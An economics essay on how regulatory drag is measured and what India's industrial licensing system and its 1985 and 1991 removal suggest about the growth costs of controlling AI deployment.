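# What past regulatory drag on growth implies for slowing AI deployment

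## What regulatory drag is and how it is measured

Regulatory drag is the amount by which rules lower an economy's growth or output below what it would otherwise have been. Economists have tried to measure it in countries including India, which had a system of industrial licences known as the License Raj from 1951 to 1991, and the United States, where a much-cited estimate is that federal rules reduce growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Now that governments have begun to control the release of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, both people who want to slow AI and people who fear a slowdown look to these measurements for a sense of how large the effects might be.

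Some writers carry the number straight across. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for tradable limits on AI, sets out the common argument that government action hampers growth, cites the American estimate, and infers that oversight of AI could slow the sector. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks the same inference. It treats the belief that safety oversight creates prohibitive friction as an assumption, and traces it through the policy submissions of OpenAI and Google. The historical figure cannot settle this dispute by itself, because the step from past to present needs four premises:

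1. The past drag was real, and the rules caused it.
2. Controls on AI resemble the past controls closely enough for the old effect to be a guide.
3. The controls would hold against evasion, exemption and relocation.
4. AI contributes enough to growth, now or soon, for the loss of part of that contribution to matter.

Different evidence bears on each premise, and the consequences differ depending on which one fails. If the rules did not cause the slow growth, there is no estimate of drag to apply to AI. If firms and users can escape the controls, those who obey still pay for compliance while AI spreads anyway. If AI adds little to growth, controls reduce growth only slightly, whatever they do for safety. Opponents of controls will see a large drag as a harm, while advocates of a slowdown will see it as evidence that regulation can slow AI.

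### Growth rates and productivity

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Economists measure the difference between two growth rates in percentage points, so a fall from 3% to 2% is a fall of one point, or a third of the original rate. People often confuse percentage points with percent. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the American estimate as a reduction in growth of around 0.8% per year. Read literally, that would lower a 3% growth rate by only 0.024 points, which is too little to notice. A drag of 0.8 points would remove more than a quarter of that growth.

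Small differences in growth rates add up to large differences in living standards. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, calculated how many years income takes to double by dividing 69 by the yearly growth rate in percent. Between 1960 and 1980, income per head grew 1.4% a year in India, which doubles it every 50 years, and 7% a year in South Korea, which doubles it every ten.

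Growth can come from using more labour and capital or from getting more out of them. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, measures the second source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming rose 2.6% in 2025 while combined inputs rose 1.7%, so total factor productivity grew 0.8% after rounding. It grew an average of 1.0% a year over 2019–25 and 0.6% over 2007–19. A drag of 0.8 points would equal all the growth these businesses got in 2025 from using their inputs better. Rules can slow growth from either source, by discouraging firms from buying machines and hiring people or by keeping them from using what they have well.

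### Level effects and growth effects

A rule may reduce an economy's size once, or it may lower its yearly growth rate. Economists call these a level effect and a growth effect. The table compares an economy that starts at 100 and grows 3% a year with one that loses 5% once, at the start, and one that grows 2% a year.

| Years later | 3% growth | 3% growth after a one-off 5% loss | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
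| 5 | 116 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 134 | 128 | 122 |
| 30 | 243 | 231 | 181 |

After 30 years, the economy with the one-off loss is still 5% behind, while the economy growing 3% is about a third larger than the one growing 2%. After five years, though, the two damaged economies are almost the same size, so a five-year study is unlikely to distinguish the two kinds of damage.

Gradual reform makes it easier to mistake a change in the level of output for a change in its growth rate. Lucas considered an inefficiency that reduces output by 5%, which he called enormous. If an economy removes it gradually over ten years, growth runs half a percentage point faster during that decade and then returns to its old rate. Projecting the extra half point forward would overstate the gain many times over. In the standard growth theory that Lucas reviewed, inefficiencies such as trade barriers affect the level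 of output but not its long-run growth rate. He thought this explained why centrally planned economies, for all their waste, had grown about as fast as market ones. He also admitted that the observed link between trade policy and fast growth was a real paradox for the theory.

Later theories include research and invention in the model, and in these theories, whether a rule affects the level of income or its growth rate depends on how ideas build on one another. In some versions, a rule that discourages innovation permanently lowers the growth rate. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, defends a version in which long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. In models of that family, most policies end up changing the level of income, though the adjustment can take decades. The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose that AI will lift growth from 2% to 3%.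 A control that delays the lift by one year would leave the economy permanently about 1% smaller than it would have been, while one that held growth at 2% for 30 years would leave output a quarter smaller by the end of that period.

### How rules slow growth, and how they help

Regulation slows growth most directly by blocking entry. If an authority can refuse a licence, some firms never start, and existing firms feel less pressure to improve. Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) compared the number of federal requirements in each industry with the records of Canadian firms. It found that the growth in requirements between 2006 and 2021 was associated with a rate of new-firm entry about a tenth lower. Authorities can also limit how large firms grow. A licence that fixes how much a factory may produce, as India's did, keeps better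 firms from taking customers from worse ones and from reaching the scale at which unit costs fall.

Delay does economic harm even when regulators eventually grant approval. The World Bank's *Do Business Regulatory Reforms Impact Economic Growth?* cites an estimate that each extra day a product waits before shipping cuts trade by more than 1%. Complying with rules also takes staff and money, though the total can be smaller than alarming figures suggest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the European Union's data-protection law, one of which found that firms stored 26% less data. Their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%, because data is a small part of their spending.

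Compliance usually burdens small firms more for their size, since much of the paperwork is the same for ten employees as for ten thousand. The European studies show this pattern. The Canadian results are mixed. Rules held back investment more among small firms but slowed output growth slightly more among large ones.

Firms that expect costs, delay or refusal also invest less. Statistics Canada estimated that the added requirements lowered growth in business investment by 9% over the period. Scarce permits are valuable, so firms spend effort on winning them that could have gone into making things. Economists call this rent-seeking. Surveys of compliance costs tend to miss it, because lobbying and favours are not counted as costs of obeying a rule.

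Rules can also raise output. Some correct market failures, in which private bargains ignore costs that fall on others or buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Others build trust, as when laws requiring companies to publish honest accounts make people more willing to invest in them. *Regulation and Growth* (Djankov, McLiesh and Ramalho, 2006) accounts for this in its index of business regulation, which gives a country a better score when its laws require companies to disclose their ownership and finances. Growth figures also leave out much of the benefit of safety rules, since preventing an accident adds little to measured output. But regulation can hold back safety too. According to *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), regulatory barriers in American freight rail have slowed the adoption of automated track inspection, which improves both safety and efficiency. The same work cautions that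 such findings do not make regulation undesirable in itself.

### Three ways of measuring the drag

Economists cannot observe the economy that would have existed without a rule. They call that economy the counterfactual, and their research designs differ mainly in how they estimate it.

Difference-in-differences can be used where a reform affects some industries and not others. Suppose a government removes the licence requirement for steel but keeps it for paper. Over the following years, steel output rises from 100 to 130 and paper output from 100 to 115. The method assumes that steel would have gained 15 points without the reform, as paper did, and attributes the other 15 to the reform. This is valid only if the two industries would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful when officials choose to free the industries with the best prospects. The estimate can overstate the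 national gain, because some of steel's growth may come from workers and capital that left paper. It can also understate the gain, because any benefit the reform brought to all industries alike, such as greater investor confidence, cancels out of the comparison. The design can therefore provide good evidence that a rule mattered but little evidence of its effect on national growth.

Cross-country studies compare regulation directly with national growth. Djankov and colleagues scored 135 countries on rules for activities such as starting a business, hiring and firing, getting credit and enforcing contracts, then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1993 to 2002. The best quarter of countries grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the worst, after adjusting for starting income, schooling, civil conflict and region. The researchers acknowledged that good rules may cause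 growth, growth may lead to good rules, or something else may produce both. To separate these possibilities, they used only the part of each country's score that its legal tradition, latitude, religion, language and starting income could predict, reasoning that a legal system settled centuries ago cannot be a response to growth in the 1990s. The link held, with less statistical certainty. The estimate is still fragile, because legal tradition and latitude are correlated with much else about a country. Adjusted growth also didn't rise steadily with better rules, since the second-best quarter trailed the best by 1.9 points and the second-worst by only 1.3.

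Estimates that follow countries through actual reforms are much smaller. Using later data from the same World Bank project, *Do Regulatory Reforms Stimulate Investment and Growth?* (Eifert 2009) found that in the year after one or more reforms, relatively poor countries grew about 0.4 points faster and relatively well-governed countries about 0.2 points faster. This does not contradict the 2.3-point estimate, because one reform is a far smaller change than a move from the worst quarter to the best. But the gain in the year after a reform may be part of a one-time rise in the level of output rather than a lasting increase in growth, and the 2.3 points should not be read as what a government could expect from changing its rules.

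The third design fits a growth model to counts of rules. In the model, firms decide how much to invest, and the number of rules in their industry affects those decisions. Economists fit the model to decades of data, then run it again with the number of rules frozen at an early year's level. The gap between the two paths is the estimated drag. The American figure of 0.8 points comes from this design, with rules frozen at their 1980 level. Unlike difference-in-differences, this design can estimate a counterfactual for a whole economy, but the answer depends on the model's equations, including whether they allow rules to affect growth at all.

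Counting rules is also a crude way to measure regulation. In Canada, federal requirements rose 37% between 2006 and 2021. In energy, transport and telecommunications, the count rose while a separate index of how far rules restrict competition fell, because governments were opening those industries to new firms and adding other requirements at the same time. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned of "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in studies that estimate total costs from an index of regulation.

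*Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* uses counts in a simpler regression, in which 1% more requirements is associated with 0.044 points less output growth a year. Requirements rose 38.8% when weighted by the size of each industry, which implies a loss of 1.7 points. The size of the effect depends on whether this is a loss in the level of output or in its yearly growth rate. Statistics Canada reports it as the total loss over fifteen years, or about 0.1 points a year. Taken literally, however, the equation ties the yearly growth rate to the stock of rules, so by 2021 Canada would have been losing 1.7 points of growth every year. That is hard to believe, and the smaller estimate is the sensible one, but the regression alone can't show which is right.

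### Slowing development and slowing deployment

Restrictions on AI can slow development, which is building models, or deployment, which is releasing them and putting them to use. Growth depends on diffusion, the spread of use through firms and households, so a model that nobody is allowed to use adds almost nothing to output. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) described AI adoption in American business as still limited but rising, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology sector.

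So far, controls on AI have acted mostly on deployment. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that a government order on June 12, 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was awaiting government approval at the end of that month. Both companies had already built the models. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for developers of the most advanced models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called voluntary in name only. Deployment can also slow in a single region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four companies and found that some models reached Europe late or never.

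Many of the people calling for a slowdown want to slow AI development rather than deployment. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) contrasts their fear of increasingly powerful systems with the position of India, which is not yet pushing the frontier and where analysts see wider adoption as the more immediate concern. India's industrial history is more relevant to deployment, because its licences controlled who could build a factory and how much it could make, mostly with techniques already in use elsewhere.

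The two are linked because sales pay for research. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), argued that companies recover much of the cost of training a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces what they recover. Ball added that nobody would build hundred-billion-dollar data centres to serve a hundred approved customers. If he is right, a long enough wait for permission to release one model also slows the building of the next.

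## How India's industrial licensing worked

India's Parliament passed the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act in October 1951, four years after independence. The Act covered factories in listed industries that had at least 50 workers and powered machinery, or at least 100 workers without it. Under the Act, as published by India Code, no private firm could open such a factory without a licence from the central government. Existing factories needed permission to expand substantially, move, or make a "new article". New articles included goods from a different category in the official list and goods with a trademark or patent that the factory had not been using when it registered, so a new brand of the same product could need a licence.

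### The case for licensing

The government wanted licensing to serve several purposes. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Industrial Licensing* (1972), a report by members of the lower house of Parliament, traced them to a 1956 policy resolution that called for faster growth, more heavy industry, less concentration of wealth, smaller gaps between regions and protection for small firms. Licensing also reflected a worry about how private owners would use scarce capital. Sharma's *Competing or Collaborating Siblings* (2006), which drew on government documents and interviews with former licensing officials, found that policymakers expected industrialists to prefer quick returns from consumer goods to investment in steel, cement and machine tools. India was also short of foreign currency, which gave officials a reason to refuse a second factory that needed imported machines if the first could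 meet demand.

Defenders of licensing could point to early activity. A government speaker told the Parliament of India (1956) that the licensing provisions were working "very smoothly" and that officials had issued about 1,450 licences for new factories. Hazari (1966), a critic of licensing, reviewed the system in *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* for the Planning Commission, which wrote India's five-year plans. He accepted that markets alone could not have industrialised India in the early 1950s, when it lacked infrastructure. He also suggested that licensing had helped to create an "urge to industrialise" in the late 1950s, because investors expected a licence to give them a near-monopoly. That protection from competition is also the main reason to think that licensing later held back productivity.

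### From application to production

A firm applied for a licence to the Ministry of Industry in New Delhi. Government engineers advised on how large the plant should be, what technology it should use and how much raw material it would need. The application then went to a Licensing Committee of officials from the ministry, the Planning Commission and other departments. The officials mainly compared existing producers' total capacity with forecast demand, and refused the newcomer if they thought the industry already had enough. Sharma's interviewees told her that a better product or a more productive process made no difference.

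*Industrial Licensing* (Mehta 1969) counted 998 licences under the first five-year plan and 4,794 under the second. To process the growing number of applications faster, the ministry kept three lists of industries from 1962 and revised them every six months. It granted licences freely to industries on the first list, sent applications from those on the second to the committee, and rejected applications from those on the third without a hearing because it judged capacity sufficient.

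An approved firm received a letter of intent, usually valid for a year, and then a licence if it made enough progress. If it needed foreign machinery, it also had to get clearance from a separate Capital Goods Committee, which rationed foreign currency. Hazari found that on 1 January 1964, 251 licensed proposals had been waiting more than a year for this clearance, including 17 licensed before 1959. India's shortage of foreign currency caused much of this delay and would have constrained these firms even without industrial licensing.

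The shortage also made the licences stricter. Sharma, following an account by the former official S. S. Marathe, describes how a system meant to guide investment came to control daily production. Import permits covered only the exact parts a firm needed, so an applicant who could once write "machine tools" now had to specify, for example, multi-spindle lathes. Officials then began writing capacity limits into licences, and over time they treated a factory's licensed capacity as the most it could legally produce.

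Inspectors rarely checked factories. The government enforced the limits mainly through its control of steel, cement, coal, fuel and railway wagons, which it allotted each year according to licensed output. Officials told Sharma, for example, that a firm licensed to make 10,000 units a year would receive only enough cement for a building sized for that output, leaving no room for an extra machine bought on the black market. Still, an official study group reported in 1978 that many firms had produced several times their licensed capacity and that the government had been unable to use the Act's penalties against them.

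The company that made Vicks cough and cold products complied with the rest of the licensing system but still got into trouble for producing too much. Gurcharan Das, then a middle manager there, tells the story in his memoir, published in part as *When Licence Raj went after Vicks Vaporub in India's peak flu season*. During a flu epidemic, the factory worked overtime and the company made record profits. Its lawyers then realised that output had passed the licensed limit, which could mean a jail sentence. The government summoned Das to Delhi, where he told a senior official that the company had only kept pharmacies stocked for sick children. The official replied that it had broken the law. The government never wrote again, and the case lapsed. This is the recollection of one man, a committed opponent of the system. But it fits the study group's finding that the government seldom managed to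 punish overproduction, though managers could not know that in advance.

### Exemptions, large business houses and small firms

The government exempted smaller investments from licensing and raised the limit many times. In 1960 it exempted industrial firms with fewer than 100 workers and no more than 1 million rupees of fixed assets. In 1964 the limit for most industries became 2.5 million rupees. Chari (2009), in *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions*, puts it at 50 million rupees in 1982 and 150 million from 1985. Sharma dates these limits to 1983 and 1990. The difference affects anyone who uses the limits to determine which firms needed a licence.

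Whether an existing factory needed a licence to expand depended on the size of the increase. Hazari reported that in the 1960s officials treated any addition of more than 10% of licensed capacity as a substantial expansion. By the early 1980s a firm could add 25% without a licence, and from 1985 it could add 49%. In the 1960s a licensed firm also needed a separate licence for each new product, even when the product involved no new investment.

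Large business groups faced additional controls because the government feared that they were using licensing to grow. A committee under Subimal Dutt, a former senior civil servant, accused them of collecting several licences in the same industry, often in collusion with officials. The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, a summary of Dutt's findings, credits the committee with prompting the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969, which added separate controls on large groups, and a 1970 industrial policy that confined them to core, heavy and export industries. According to Chari, the act applied to groups with assets above 200 million rupees, and they could not use the ordinary exemptions from licensing. These rules put the tightest limits on the groups best able to finance large modern plants.

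The government also reserved a list of products that only small firms could start making. The list grew from 47 products in 1967 to more than 800 by the end of the 1980s. Exemption spared small firms from applying for a licence, while reservation stopped large firms from entering a market, even if they could make the product more cheaply.

### How licences could slow growth

A firm could lose years of output waiting for clearance, and limits on size kept factories small. Chari cites an estimate that the average Indian manufacturing firm in 1990 was less than a tenth the size of its American counterpart. Licensing was not the only reason. India also reserved some products for small firms, which directly limited the size of some producers, and problems such as poor access to credit could keep firms small too.

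Sharma found little sign that firms stayed small to avoid needing a licence. Few factories had assets just below the exemption limit, and only the largest 1% or so of exempt factories came close to using their full allowance.

Licences also protected existing producers. A firm with a licence knew that the committee would turn rivals away as long as official forecasts showed enough capacity, and import controls kept out most foreign competition. In the average Indian manufacturing industry in 1981, the four largest firms sold 54% of output, compared with 32% in the United States in 1977. Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai, in *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970), argued that industrial licences and import controls had together removed both domestic and foreign competition. They also objected that officials had no sound economic criteria for choosing among applicants. The Monopolies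 Inquiry Commission had reached a similar judgement in 1965, blaming high costs on leading firms that did not exert themselves because they expected no competition from abroad.

Some firms used the demand test against their rivals. Officials counted licensed capacity even if nobody had built it, so unused licences could still lead them to judge an industry full. Hazari examined the Birla group, one of India's largest, and found 938 applications between 1957 and mid-1966, of which the committee approved 375. Many approvals seemed to produce nothing. One Birla company, Manjushree Industries, held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, with share capital of 5,000 rupees and almost no other assets. Another obtained a licence to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and asked to transfer the licence to a tea company under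 the same management.

Hazari concluded that the Birla group tended to "pre-empt licensable capacity" in many industries, but called it an open question how far its applications had shut out other firms. His records were incomplete, and some licences that looked idle may have been used through channels he could not see. Officials later gave stronger testimony, telling Sharma that they had received as many as seven applications for the same item on one day, all with identical spelling mistakes.

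Licences also encouraged rent-seeking, a term Anne Krueger introduced in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Suppose a permit allows a firm to import goods for 100 rupees and sell them for 150. Competing firms will spend up to 50 rupees to get it. They may pay for lobbyists and offices in Delhi, or build factory space they do not need because the government allocates permits by capacity. Economists had usually counted only the trade that a restriction prevented as a loss. Krueger added the resources people used up in competing for permits, and argued that these could be the larger loss.

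Krueger estimated that the permits and other favours available in India in 1964 were worth about 7% of national income. Most of that came from import permits, and the figure measures what the favours were worth rather than what firms spent to win them, so it is not the cost of the License Raj, though it is often read that way. A bribe, for instance, moves money from a firm to an official without necessarily using up any resources. Krueger replied that bribes make official posts more valuable, so people spend years competing for those posts instead.

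Licensing was also limited as a planning tool, because officials could refuse a factory but a licence did not oblige anyone to build one. Hazari pointed out that the system did not track whether firms met their capacity targets or what the new output cost, and failed to stop investment in low-priority goods. The Dutt committee found much the same in 1969.

### The comparison with East Asia

India's economy grew about 3.5% a year between 1950 and 1980, while South Korea's and Taiwan's grew more than twice as fast for much of that time. The gap was wider in industry. *Big Reforms but Small Payoffs* (Gupta, Hasan and Kumar, 2009) reports that South Korean manufacturing grew about 17% a year between 1960 and 1980. Critics of the License Raj, including Das, often treat this gap as a measure of how much it slowed India's growth.

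The contrast with East Asia cannot isolate the effect of licensing, because India differed in many other ways. Gupta and colleagues list strict labour laws, weak infrastructure and scarce credit among the common explanations for India's poor industrial record. India also taxed and restricted imports heavily, while South Korea pushed its firms to export. South Korea's government also intervened in the economy, steering credit towards chosen industries and firms.

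Licensing also applied directly to only a small part of the economy. Registered manufacturing, which includes all the factories that needed licences, made up about 9% of state output between 1980 and 1997 (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008, *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*). If licensing had halved this sector's growth from 10% a year to 5%, the direct loss would have been about 0.45 percentage points of national growth. Income per head grew 5.6 points a year faster in South Korea than in India over 1960–80, on the figures Lucas used. The total loss from licensing could be larger than the direct loss, since cheaper machinery would have helped other industries and a faster-growing sector would have become a larger share of the economy. Even so, most of the gap probably had other causes.

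### Removal in 1985 and 1991

The government had begun to dismantle the system much earlier. It delicensed 11 industries in May 1966 and another 29 that November, on the grounds that they needed few imports, then brought licensing back for them in 1973. Successive committees found that licensing was failing but recommended keeping it with changes.

By the early 1980s the case for reform was stronger. Chari describes a long productivity slowdown in the 1970s and a growing recognition that the rules encouraged corruption and restricted competition. The decisive change came when Indira Gandhi's assassination in October 1984 brought her son Rajiv to power. His government delicensed about a third of industries in 1985, partly through an order that Indian Kanoon, an online law library, dates to 18 March. Estimates of the share of registered manufacturing output this covered range from 24% in Chari's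 data to 48% in that of Aghion and colleagues, who used broader industry categories. The government also relaxed the rules for everyone else. It raised the exemption limits, let factories running above 80% of capacity increase their licensed output by at least a third, and raised the asset threshold for large business groups from 200 million to 1 billion rupees.

The second wave came in 1991, when India was close to running out of the foreign currency it needed to pay for imports and service its debts. The new prime minister, Narasimha Rao, turned to the International Monetary Fund, which made reform a condition of its loan. Rao's government abolished licensing for most of the remaining industries. It kept the requirement for a short list, citing security, safety, the environment and "articles of elitist consumption", and about a tenth of industries still needed licences in 1997.

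Rao's government also devalued the rupee, cut tariffs and opened many industries to foreign investors. Chari judged the effects of these changes too hard to separate from those of delicensing, and ended his study before they took effect. The 1985 wave gives researchers a cleaner comparison because it ended licensing for some industries and kept it for others while trade policy changed much less.

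## What India gained when licences were removed

Economists have measured the effects of delicensing mainly by comparing freed industries with those that still needed licences. They agree that new factories opened but disagree about most other effects. The largest estimate is that productivity rose about 22% in the industries freed in 1985. Researchers using later years of the same government survey found no average gain from delicensing. Even a 22% gain would have added only about half a percent to India's output, because the freed industries were a small part of the economy.

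### Factories, output and labour law

Aghion and colleagues used the government's Annual Survey of Industries, which covers registered factories, to follow an average of 64 industries in each of India's 16 main states from 1980 to 1997. Using difference-in-differences, they found that delicensing raised the number of factories in an industry by about 6%. They estimated that output rose by about 3%, but the margin of error runs from a 5% loss to a 12% gain, so it is unclear whether delicensing raised output on average.

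The effect of delicensing varied widely between states. Compared with industries that kept licensing, output in the delicensed industries rose in nine states and fell in seven, and eleven of these sixteen effects were statistically significant. Aghion and colleagues traced the differences to labour law. India's Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 set out how employers and workers should settle disputes, and states later amended it in different directions. The researchers scored each state by adding one point for each year in which its amendments favoured workers and subtracting one for each year in which they favoured employers. By 1997 West Bengal's score was plus four and Andhra Pradesh's was minus three. Each extra point reduced the effect of delicensing on output by about five percentage points.

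By 1997, output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu was about 10% higher than it would have been if labour law had made no difference to the effect of delicensing. By the same measure, output was 9% lower in Maharashtra and 18% lower in West Bengal. The researchers argue that firms expanded most in states whose laws favoured employers, which lowered prices and caused less productive factories in other states to shrink. If they are right, the gains in some states came partly from losses in others, and delicensing could have shifted a lot of production between states while changing the national total very little.

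A state might also have changed its labour law because of how its industries were doing. The pattern still held when the researchers used only the scores from 1980, before either wave of delicensing, and when they predicted each state's law from its earlier union membership and its land-tenure system under British rule. The scores are crude, since a minor amendment can count as much as a major one.

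### The productivity gain from the 1985 reform

Chari's 2009 working paper studied only the 1985 reform, using narrower industry categories. It covers 211 industries, 41 of which the government freed from licensing. Between 1985 and 1988, output in these 41 grew about 32% relative to the other industries, with no relative change in the number of factories. Between 1988 and 1991, the number of factories grew about 36% relative to the others. Chari suggests that existing firms could expand at once, while new firms took years to enter.

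To turn these changes into an estimate of productivity, Chari built a model in which licensing imposes two costs on a firm: a cost of entering the industry, and a cost that rises with the amount it produces. Both costs protect inefficient firms from better ones. In the model,

productivity gain = (fall in output cost + fall in entry cost) ÷ (k + 2)

where the changes are in logarithms and k describes how productivity varies across firms. Chari estimated a fall of 0.22 in the output cost, a fall of 0.70 in the entry cost, and a k of about 2.2. The gain is therefore 0.92 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.22.

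The formula also resolves a contradiction in the working paper. The abstract attributes 25% of the gain to easier entry and 75% to looser limits on size, while the introduction and results give the opposite split. Entry costs account for 0.70 of the 0.92, so about three quarters of the gain came from easier entry, and the abstract has the shares reversed. The abstract of Chari's published 2011 version gives no figures. An earlier draft, *The aggregate productivity effects of entry and output restrictions* (2008), put the gain at nearly 28% and split it almost equally between the two. The estimate changed so much between drafts that it probably depends heavily on modelling choices.

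The 22% is also less certain than it looks. The survey did not track individual factories from year to year, so Chari inferred productivity from changes in their average size. Factories in the freed industries grew at first, then new entrants brought the average back to about where it had started. In that case, the model's productivity gain equals the estimated fall in the output cost, so the whole result depends on one regression coefficient, 0.22, whose margin of error runs from about 0.08 to 0.36. Uncertainty about whether average size returned to its starting point widens the range further.

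The freed industries may also have been growing faster already. Between 1983 and 1985, before the reform, their output grew about 12% more than that of other industries. Chari saw little evidence of a real difference, because a gap of that size could be due to chance. But if that lead in growth had continued until 1991, it would account for about 70% of their extra output growth after the reform.

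Chari also looked for direct evidence that workers had moved to better factories by measuring how closely a factory's share of its industry's workers tracked its output per worker. This link tripled in strength in the freed industries between 1985 and 1988 and barely changed elsewhere. That fits his account, though output per worker can also rise because a firm buys more machines, without any gain in total factor productivity.

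Chari found a 36% increase in factories, while Aghion and colleagues found only 6%. Aghion and colleagues counted an industry as delicensed if any part of it was, so products that still needed licences may have diluted their estimate. They also averaged the effect over all the years after delicensing, including the roughly three years before new factories appeared. These choices could explain their smaller estimate, but they do not show which estimate is more accurate.

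### Productivity after 1991

Harrison, Martin and Nataraj (2011), in *Learning versus Stealing*, studied registered manufacturing from 1985 to 2004, when its productivity grew by 18%. They separated growth in the average firm's productivity ("learning") from growth due to productive firms taking market share from others ("stealing"). Learning accounted for about 16 of the 18 percentage points, and stealing contributed mainly in the few years after 1991. Between 1985 and 1990, market share moved towards less productive firms, which is hard to reconcile with Chari's finding that workers moved to better factories in the industries freed in 1985. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measure productivity differently and the freed industries were only about a quarter of the sector.

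Harrison and colleagues then used differences between industries to estimate what each reform contributed. Lower tariffs on the materials and parts that factories buy raised productivity by about 22%, while the estimated effect of delicensing was −0.4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tariff effect is larger than all the productivity growth of the period, so it can be right only if productivity would otherwise have fallen. The researchers' estimates imply that it would have, but the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

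The estimate of zero effect from delicensing is consistent with Chari, because the regressions start in 1986 and so have no data from before the 1985 delicensing. The estimate comes from industries that the government freed in 1991 or later, when it was also cutting tariffs and admitting foreign investors. It suggests that the later delicensing added little on average to what those other reforms achieved.

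Delicensing was associated with a 4–5% rise in average productivity in states without ports and in industries that faced few imports, but the effect reversed in states with ports and industries with many imports. This suggests that domestic competition mattered most where firms faced little competition from abroad. Productivity also rose 4.6% among firms with at least 100 workers. These subgroup results are weaker evidence than the overall average, because testing many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. Harrison and colleagues also found that the reforms had largely similar effects on productivity in states with different labour laws, whereas Aghion and colleagues had found large differences in output. Labour law may have affected where firms produced without affecting how productive they became.

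Bollard, Klenow and Sharma (2013), in *India's Mysterious Manufacturing Miracle*, found a large but imprecisely measured increase in productivity growth between 1980–92 and 1993–2007. The increase came from improvement within plants of at least 200 workers. They could not reliably link an industry's productivity growth to delicensing, tariff cuts, foreign investment or the end of small-firm reservation. They found that, even on a generous reading, these reforms together explain less than a third of productivity growth from 1980 to 2007. An earlier draft, Klenow, Sharma and Bollard (2011), put the share at less than a quarter, and people still cite the lower figure.

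This result limits how much of India's manufacturing growth delicensing can explain, since it was only one of the four reforms. But the study, like the others, compares industries with each other, so it would miss any benefit of reform that all industries shared.

### New products, research and firm size

Under the License Raj, a firm needed permission to make a new product, so delicensing should have led firms to launch more products. Şeker and Ulu (2022), in *Effects of Policy Reforms on Firm Innovation*, tested this on publicly traded manufacturers between 1989 and 1995. They compared firms in industries delicensed during those years, mostly in 1991, with firms in industries delicensed earlier. Allowing for tariffs and foreign investment, the newly delicensed firms had about 5% more products in the first year after delicensing and 3% more in the second. By the third year the difference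 had disappeared.

Şeker and Ulu add the two yearly figures to get a gain of 8%. The sum may be too high, because the regression's outcome is the number of products a firm makes each year, not the number it adds. The average firm made about two products, so even an 8% gain is only about one extra product for every six firms. These products were new to the firm but not necessarily to India. The gain also looks like a one-time increase rather than faster growth, since firms adjusted within two years and their lead then stopped growing.

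In *The Unequal Effect of India's Industrial Liberalization on Firms' Decision to Innovate*, Bas and Paunov also found that firms in industries freed from licensing were 9% more likely to invest in research and development than firms in other industries. After the reforms, the largest quarter of firms were 23% more likely to do so than the smallest quarter. Spending on research is a weaker sign of progress than a better product, but the result fits the idea that firms protected from rivals have less reason to innovate.

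The gains went mostly to small and large firms. In *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size*, Alfaro and Chari (2014) found that industries used resources more efficiently after delicensing and that many small firms entered. (This is Anusha Chari, not the economist who studied the 1985 reform.) The large established firms stayed dominant and kept growing, while the share of medium-sized firms fell, a pattern they call the "shrinking middle". Removing the licence requirement let people start firms, but something else seems to have stopped small firms from growing into large ones.

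Habits formed under licensing may have outlasted it. Gautam (2026), in *Licence Raj Legacy Still Haunts Corporate Innovation In India*, reports a study of 6,216 manufacturers from 1993 to 2005 by Manish Popli of the Indian Institute of Management Indore. Popli measured a firm's exposure to licensing as the number of years between its founding and 1991. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between firms, went with 7.9% fewer new product launches. The link was weaker in fast-changing industries and stronger in those with many growth opportunities, where firms may have felt less need to change. Goyal and Popli (2025), in *History is prologue*, found that exposure also reduced investment in innovation.

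Popli's explanation is that firms had learned to pursue permits and political connections and kept doing so after licences were removed. But he measures a firm's exposure to licensing by its age in 1991, and older firms may launch fewer products in any country. Comparing firms of the same age in industries freed in 1985 and in 1991 would help separate the effect of licensing from that of age. If Popli is right, studies that cover only the first few years after a reform will understate the harm licensing did.

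### What the gain adds up to

Chari's estimate implies a gain of roughly half a percent for the whole economy. The industries freed in 1985 made 24% of registered manufacturing output, and registered manufacturing made about 9% of state output, so they accounted for about 2.2% of the total. A 22% gain in those industries is about 0.48% of total output, or 0.08 percentage points of growth a year over the six years from 1985 to 1991.

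The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain in total output |
|---|---|
| 22% gain in the industries freed in 1985 | 0.5% |
| 8% gain in those industries, the low end of the margin of error | 0.2% |
| 36% gain in those industries, the high end | 0.8% |
| 22% gain in all registered manufacturing | 2.0% |
| 22% gain in the industries freed in 1985, measured on sales | 1.4% |

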